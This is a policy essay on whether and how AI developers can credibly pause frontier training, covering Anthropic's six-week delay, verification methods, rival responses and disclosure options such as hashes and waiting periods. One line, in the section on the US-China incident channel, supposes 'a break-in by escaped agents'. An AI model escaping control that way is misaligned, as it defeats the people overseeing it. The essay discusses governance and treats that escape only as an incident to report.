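A company's motives for announcing a pause are hard to establish, because it can sincerely fear its models and still profit from saying so. Those motives matter less to a rival than whether a company that was not really slowing down would have made the same announcement. The more a pause costs, the less likely this is, because a company that only wants good publicity can get it more cheaply in other ways.

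### How much the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic's share price does not measure the cost. It rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, which, taken alone, would suggest that investors either thought the delay cost the company nothing or valued its reputation for caution more than six weeks of training.

But Anthropic was joining the MSCI indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy. Before the listing, the bank Berenberg had estimated that index funds of all kinds could buy more than $19 billion of shares in the first month. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, also reported another firm's estimate that these purchases could amount to 29% of the shares sold in the offering. With so few shares available to trade, purchases that large could move the price substantially.

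The index explanation is also incomplete. MSCI had announced the addition more than a week earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, so traders could have bought in advance. Joining an index does not guarantee a rise. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they entered the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

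The share price was swinging widely anyway. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reported that it fell to $73.85 on 25 November, and it had recovered by about 24% before the essay appeared. Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus since October, so the price may already have reflected much of its effect.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, provides a better measure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that the group's model estimated the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the model slightly understated the delay. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time.

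The same model predicts a larger effect from the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic adopted as an experiment. If the company kept to it for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Lifland stressed that the group's figures for waiting periods are uncertain, and nobody has been able to test such a model against the events it predicts.

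Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" could be consistent with the estimate of two to three days. He was comparing the delay with the few months that separate leading companies, and a company can lose customers by releasing a product late even if the whole field reaches dangerous capabilities at almost the same time. But he counted six calendar weeks, and a company that keeps its researchers working loses less time than that.

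The delay was therefore probably a real but modest sacrifice, and it is a modest signal too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is serious about holding back. It expects a serious company to announce a delay like this with probability 0.8 and a company that only wants publicity to do so with probability 0.5. The announcement raises its belief to 62%, which is below the two-thirds it would need to pause in the game above. For a pause that required a much larger sacrifice, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.1, which would raise the same 50% belief to 86%. These numbers are illustrative. Keeping Mythos from general release for about four months was probably closer to the larger sacrifice, since it held back a finished product that customers wanted.

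### What evidence could verify a pause

Verification, which here means evidence that the pausing developer does not control, would let a rival believe a pause without guessing at the developer's motives. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, and thought that tracking their computing power and energy use would help. Researchers have since worked out some of the methods in more detail.

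Records of computing are the most direct evidence of whether a company has paused training, because pretraining a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the copies on a sample of chips matched it. Tracking chip sales would make it harder to train on chips the inspectors did not know about. A company that started a large run during a supposed pause would then risk inspectors finding weights that the company could not explain.

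This would require changes to the chips' software and access to the data centres, and a rival has neither today. Simpler records are less informative. Electricity use would reveal a pause if the chips stood idle, but a developer that delays pretraining can use the same chips to serve customers or run small experiments. An outsider watching Anthropic's power consumption in December might see no change. Companies that rent out computing power also have usage records, but some of them invest in AI developers or compete with them.

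Inspectors inside the company could find out what the chips were doing by reading the logs, questioning managers and comparing the current schedule with older versions. Embedded evaluators could do this work, but they depend on the company for access and may need its permission to publish. They might also miss a project at a site nobody had told them about.

Staff are a third source of evidence. If 150 people would know that an announced pause was false, and each was as likely to talk as someone who knows of a secret pause, the chance that someone would expose it within six weeks would again be about 84%. An outsider who at first thought the pause 70% likely to be real could raise that to about 93% if six weeks passed and no employee contradicted the company. This works only if the pause is public, because employees cannot contradict a claim the company has not made. The 84% is also probably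 too high, since employees may own shares, fear dismissal or know only a small part of the project.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verification: one based on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, including programmes for whistleblowers. Using several at once would make cheating harder, because a company or state would have to defeat all of them. Much of the hardware still needed research and development, and inspectors would need safeguards against spying and tampering. These methods also suit an agreement with fixed rules better than a single company's announcement. An inspector can check that a developer has trained no model above a certain size, but a claim that the developer would otherwise have started in November is harder to check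 because it concerns an abandoned plan.

The simplest way to close that gap is to record the plan beforehand. If a developer deposited its training schedule with an independent body every few months, that body could later confirm that a date had moved without publishing the schedule. A developer that had paused secretly could use the record to prove it later, but would still have lost the months in which rivals might have joined the pause had they known about it.

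Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune after the summer's pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions to slow down.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI answered Amodei's essay within hours but did not announce a matching pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They set no thresholds or dates, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that they did not say what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

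The statement supports the argument that secrecy hinders coordination. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI was increasingly making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They gave the September pause as an example and said it had brought a real competitive disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had acknowledged such a disadvantage too. If both companies dislike slowing down alone and would prefer to do it together, their situation resembles the game in which racing alone is worth 3. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also say they wanted everyone to slow down, so these statements do not show which game they are in.

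OpenAI offered some evidence as well. It published figures for its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 gives the correct next token an average probability of one in eight (using the geometric mean), and better models score lower. If every developer published this number regularly, a long period without improvement would suggest that a developer had slowed down. But the figures are self-reported, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that developers calculate them differently. Rivals would also learn from a sudden improvement how much progress is possible.

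Neither OpenAI nor Google visibly slowed its releases. By 3 December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was calling OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reported that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November.

The essay appeared twelve days after Neon, so Google's releases cannot have been a response to it. Google could have read about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus on 26 October, but it must have trained these models earlier. The releases show only that Google did not hold back finished products once the delay was public. A company that decided to match Anthropic would probably postpone its own next pretraining run, and outsiders might not notice for months unless the company announced the delay.

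Amodei expects rivals to copy safety practices that attract recruits, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This could extend to a pause if job applicants know about it. He concedes that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. A rival can most easily do both by adopting practices that take little effort and leaving out long pauses.

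### Whether a pause could persuade China

The AI Futures Project thinks a much larger pause could help bring about an agreement with China. Lifland wrote that the best course would be to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, he wrote, American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

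Amodei opposes a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. But he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export restrictions on advanced technology. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety will take. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and mentions international coordination only briefly. Lifland thinks this would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no domestic policy could be enough. If the lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it, even if every American developer joined in. A delay of several years would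 be possible only if China slowed down too.

Giving up much of the lead would make a pause a more credible signal than Anthropic's delay. Chinese leaders might still see it as a trick or a sign of weakness, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have seen American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. They would also want to know whether the American government backed it, since a company that pauses on its own can resume whenever it likes.

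An agreement between the United States and China to pause AI training would be harder to verify than the ban on hydrogen bomb tests that Vannevar Bush suggested in 1952. Other countries could have detected a bomb test from its fallout, without inspectors, but a data centre that has stopped training can look the same from outside as one that is still training. An American pause could open negotiations with China, but an agreement that lasted for years would need inspectors or monitored chips in both countries.

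## Telling fewer people, telling later or telling less

A developer that pauses can tell only some people, tell the public later, or announce the pause without giving the reason. Rivals and thieves then learn less, but the people who could check the pause or join it usually learn less too.

### Telling a government or other developers in confidence

If a developer tells only a government, officials learn that it has stopped and probably why. As long as they keep quiet, rivals get no sign that the capability is feasible, and thieves get no sign of where to find it. Officials can also ask for evidence, and could make other developers stop if the law allowed it. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants authorities to be able to stop internal training and use as well as releases.

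Telling officials in confidence achieves little if they do nothing with the information. Other developers cannot match the pause until someone tells them about it, and the public cannot judge whether the government reacted sensibly. Officials may also want the capability for their own intelligence services and press the developer to resume. Each person told could leak the news, as Senator Johnson did with the superbomb in 1949.

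A government could pass on the warning without naming the developer, but this hides little when few companies work at the frontier. If four companies could have reached the capability, a thief has a one in four chance of guessing the right one, and a well-funded thief can try all four. A rival among the four has a one in three chance because it can rule itself out.

A developer can also warn its competitors without telling the public. The competitors can then match the pause, within the limits of antitrust law. But a competitor that refuses to pause still has the evidence that the capability is feasible. The developer could ask for a promise to pause before giving its reason, but few companies would agree without knowing why, and the request itself would show that something had happened.

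### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Amodei called it an "incident reporting hotline", which suggests that it is for things that have already gone wrong. A break-in by escaped agents would fit that description, but a precaution like Anthropic's pretraining delay might not. It is also unclear whether a company could use the channel or would have to ask its government to send the message.

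In a similar arrangement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Neither had to report a new weapon that worked as intended. If the AI channel has the same limits, it would do little to coordinate pauses over capabilities that developers find in their own tests.

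If a government used it to report such a pause, the other government would learn that the capability was feasible and which country had it, though not necessarily which company. It could then warn its own developers, or fund them to catch up. It might also suspect a trick, since a short message contains no proof.

A communication channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined its request for a call between the two countries' defence ministers.

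### Evaluators who confirm the pause but not its cause

A developer could let independent evaluators see everything but have them tell the public only that the pause is real. Rivals would not have to rely on the developer's word, and they would not learn what the model can do. Everyone would still know who had paused, so the pause would signal which developer has the capability.

Two projects that METR carried out at Anthropic in 2026 show how this might work, although neither was designed to verify a pause. In the first, which it finished in October, METR reviewed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The reviewers interviewed about 15 employees and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation and staff surveys. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building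 AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

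Readers had to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

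Anthropic said it wanted to redact information that could speed up other developers. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

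Rivals could still learn a good deal from the public version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that it listed three unreleased models by codename and said their training had ended in roughly July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the old rate in an earlier document. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, so a competitor could infer that progress inside Anthropic was faster than its products showed.

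Others drew conclusions that METR had not stated. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the public version with Anthropic's safety policy and judged that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic had told investors only that it might do so imminently. The newsletter thezvi took the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish.

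An evaluator who confirmed only that a pause was real would reveal much less, because confirming this requires no measurements or forecasts. Each further remark would narrow the possible reasons for the pause. For example, if the evaluator added that the pause was justified, rivals would know that someone independent had seen a serious problem.

METR's second project, which began in October, is closer to what a pause would require. Six METR employees became embedded evaluators at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the evaluators can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain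 details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR can publicly object to a redaction it thinks goes too far, without revealing the redacted content.

None of these categories obviously includes the existence of a pause, so METR could probably disclose a pause that Anthropic preferred to keep secret. It could not have done so under the terms of the earlier review. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

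Insiders can be wrong or have too little information. During the first review, METR several times changed its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress, as the company supplied more detailed information. Evaluators who knew about only some of the company's projects might confirm a pause too readily.

They are also a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic generally keeps its model architecture from the embedded team because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

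These barriers limit how much evaluators can help developers coordinate. METR has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, so a single organisation might one day have staff inside several developers and be able to assure each that the others had stopped, but only if every company let the teams share that one fact.

### Disclosure after a fixed time

Security researchers often announce a software flaw in two steps. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial that adds an early notice to its usual 90-day deadline. Project Zero announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires within about a week of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The notice tells users that a problem exists while giving attackers little help in finding it.

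A developer could treat a pause the same way by announcing it at once and explaining it after 90 days. It could also keep the pause secret until then, which would delay the location signal too. But the details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once the maker has fixed it and users have updated, whereas a dangerous capability is just as feasible after 90 days. The delay therefore helps only if rivals have reached the capability in the meantime or the developer has made its weights harder to steal.

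A 90-day delay might cover the gap between leading American companies, but not the lag of four to seven months that AISI estimated for the best open-weight models on cyber tasks. It is also often too long for coordination. If a developer kept a six-week pause secret for 90 days, the pause would end almost seven weeks before other developers learned of it.

Someone other than the developer must enforce the deadline, because outsiders who don't know about the pause can't object to an extension. A regulator or an embedded evaluator could keep a copy of the explanation and publish it on the agreed day, unless doing so would expose a weakness the developer hasn't yet fixed.

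### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A developer that wants to prove later that it paused can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed and dated envelope:

1. The developer writes a dated document that states what it has paused and why, and adds a long random number.
2. It puts the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters.
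3. It publishes the string where it cannot alter it afterwards, for example in a newspaper.
4. Months later it releases the file. Anyone can apply the same function and check that the result matches the published string.

Changing even a comma would produce a completely different string. To cheat, the developer could try to prepare two files with the same string, one that recorded a pause and one that did not. With SHA-256 this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or more than ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. Without it, they could try likely sentences, such as "We stopped training on 3 November", and compare the resulting strings with the published one.

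A matching hash proves that this exact file existed by the day the hash appeared. If Anthropic had published a hash of its training schedule in the summer, it could have answered Tech Trenches' complaint that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date.

A published hash would not have proved that Anthropic meant to keep to the schedule, because a company can hash a false document as easily as a true one. It can also publish two hashes, one of a file that records a pause and one of a file that records no pause, and later reveal whichever file suits it, or neither.

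Regular publication would solve part of this problem. A developer could publish exactly one hash on the first of every month and reveal the document behind it a year later, whether or not it had paused. An embedded evaluator could check and digitally sign the document before the developer computed the hash, which would give readers independent evidence that the document was true.

Publishing hashes on a regular schedule also keeps them from revealing the pause. If a developer published them only when it paused, rivals could date the pause and would start guessing at the reason. Galileo prompted similar guessing in 1610 when he announced a discovery about Saturn as a string of scrambled letters, so that he could later prove he had been first. The astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble them and wrongly concluded that Galileo had discovered two moons of Mars.

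### Announcing a pause without its reason

The American committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 wanted to describe the weapon's effects without explaining how to ignite it. An AI developer can go further and announce a pause without describing any capability. Thieves still learn which developer to watch. Competitors learn less about what is feasible, but they also don't learn which of their own models would warrant a similar pause.

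How much people can guess depends on what the developer has stopped. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The story did not mention what the model could do, but a reader could infer that Anthropic had trained a new model and had some reason not to use it fully, which is more than the pretraining delay revealed.

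A developer may also rule out a particular reason, as Amodei did when he denied that an incident had prompted the pretraining delay. This probably reassured customers and investors, but the company could still have delayed because it was worried about what the next model would be able to do.

Denials of this kind have a hidden cost if a company issues them only when they are true. Suppose three in ten of its pauses follow an incident. If it denies an incident whenever it honestly can, any pause without a denial must have followed one. If it denies one in only half of the cases where it could, the chance that an unexplained pause followed an incident is

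0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%

If the company never comments, the chance stays at 30%. Each honest denial therefore makes its later silences more revealing. False denials would hide the pattern but carry legal risk, and embedded evaluators could contradict them.

The US Navy has long avoided this problem by refusing to confirm or deny that a ship carries nuclear weapons. Denying it for every ship without them would reveal which ships had them. The refusal can strain alliances. In 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether it was nuclear-armed, and the following year the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. A developer that never explained its pauses could likewise keep its secrets but lose the trust of people who wanted an answer.

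### Waiting periods

If every new frontier model triggers the same delay, outsiders can't infer from the delay whether a particular model is dangerous. Anthropic is trying this on a small scale. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News, it will still use the model for safety and security research during those days if it has judged the model safe for internal use. The wait gives people time to study the new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

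Amodei recommends a longer wait for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified government agency increase it substantially. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much each measure would delay later milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
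| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The second row assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous. By comparison, the group estimated the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at two to three days. A short wait that a company repeats for every model may therefore slow AI more than a single longer pause, and it reveals less.

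A developer that announces the start of each wait still tells rivals that it has just finished a model better than any before it. Longer waits make even this harder to detect. Anthropic finished three models between July and October 2026, so if all of them had qualified, 90-day waits would have overlapped, and an outsider would have seen one almost continuous delay. The rule covers only the use of a model to build its successors, so a developer that stopped all internal use or held back a release would still stand out.

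The signal becomes stronger again when someone extends a wait. Suppose one new model in ten turns out to be dangerous, and the developer extends the wait for half of the dangerous models but only 5% of the others. An extension then raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 53%. If an agency also extended one wait in five at random, an extension would raise it to only 22%. Random extensions would delay some models unnecessarily, and companies would probably resist that. A longer standard wait is a simpler solution, because developers could finish more of their investigations without an extension.

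Anthropic's pretraining delay has the same weakness. If the company extends the delay beyond January, rivals could read the extension as a sign of trouble, although slow security work would also explain it.

Competitors can easily copy a fixed wait, and evaluators can check it against logs of how the company used the model. Evaluators would need a clear rule for what counts as a new frontier model and where safety research ends. Steven Adler, who wanted pacing to be predictable and verifiable, also told Fortune that companies should use the extra time to build the serious preventative controls he thought were still missing.

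A routine wait also gives governments and the public no warning. It follows dangerous and ordinary models alike, so the developer would still need another way to report a dangerous capability.

### How the options compare

The first and last rows of this table show full secrecy and full publicity for comparison. The signal columns describe what rivals and thieves can learn.

| Option | Feasibility signal | Location signal | Coordination | Verification | Trust |
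|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pause | None unless it leaks | None unless it leaks | None | None | Falls if the pause comes out |
| Confidential notice to a government | None unless it leaks | None unless it leaks | Only if officials act | Officials can ask for evidence | Little public benefit |
| Confidential notice to other developers | Strong for the most capable rivals | Limited to those rivals | Possible within antitrust law | Weak without inspection | Little public benefit |
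| US–China incident channel | Reaches the other government | Country, perhaps not company | Possible, but scope unclear | Weak without inspection | Little public benefit |
| Evaluators confirm the pause, not its cause | Weak | Strong | Possible, but rivals lack the reason | Good if access is broad | Good if evaluators can publish freely |
| Pause disclosed after a fixed time | Delayed | Delayed | None during a short pause | Only afterwards | Depends on an enforced deadline |
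| Hash now, document later | None at first if hashes are routine | None at first if hashes are routine | None until opened | Proves the date, not the truth | Modest |
| Public pause without a reason | Weak to moderate | Strong | Possible, but rivals lack the reason | None by itself | Mixed |
| Public pause with a denial of any incident | Weak to moderate | Strong | Possible, but rivals lack the reason | Only if evaluators can check | Good until a denial is missing |
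| Routine waiting period | Weak until someone extends it | Weak to moderate | Easy to copy | Good with access to logs | Good if outsiders check it |
| Public pause with the capability named | Strong | Strong | Easiest to match, but may tempt rivals | Possible if the developer shares evidence | Potentially highest |
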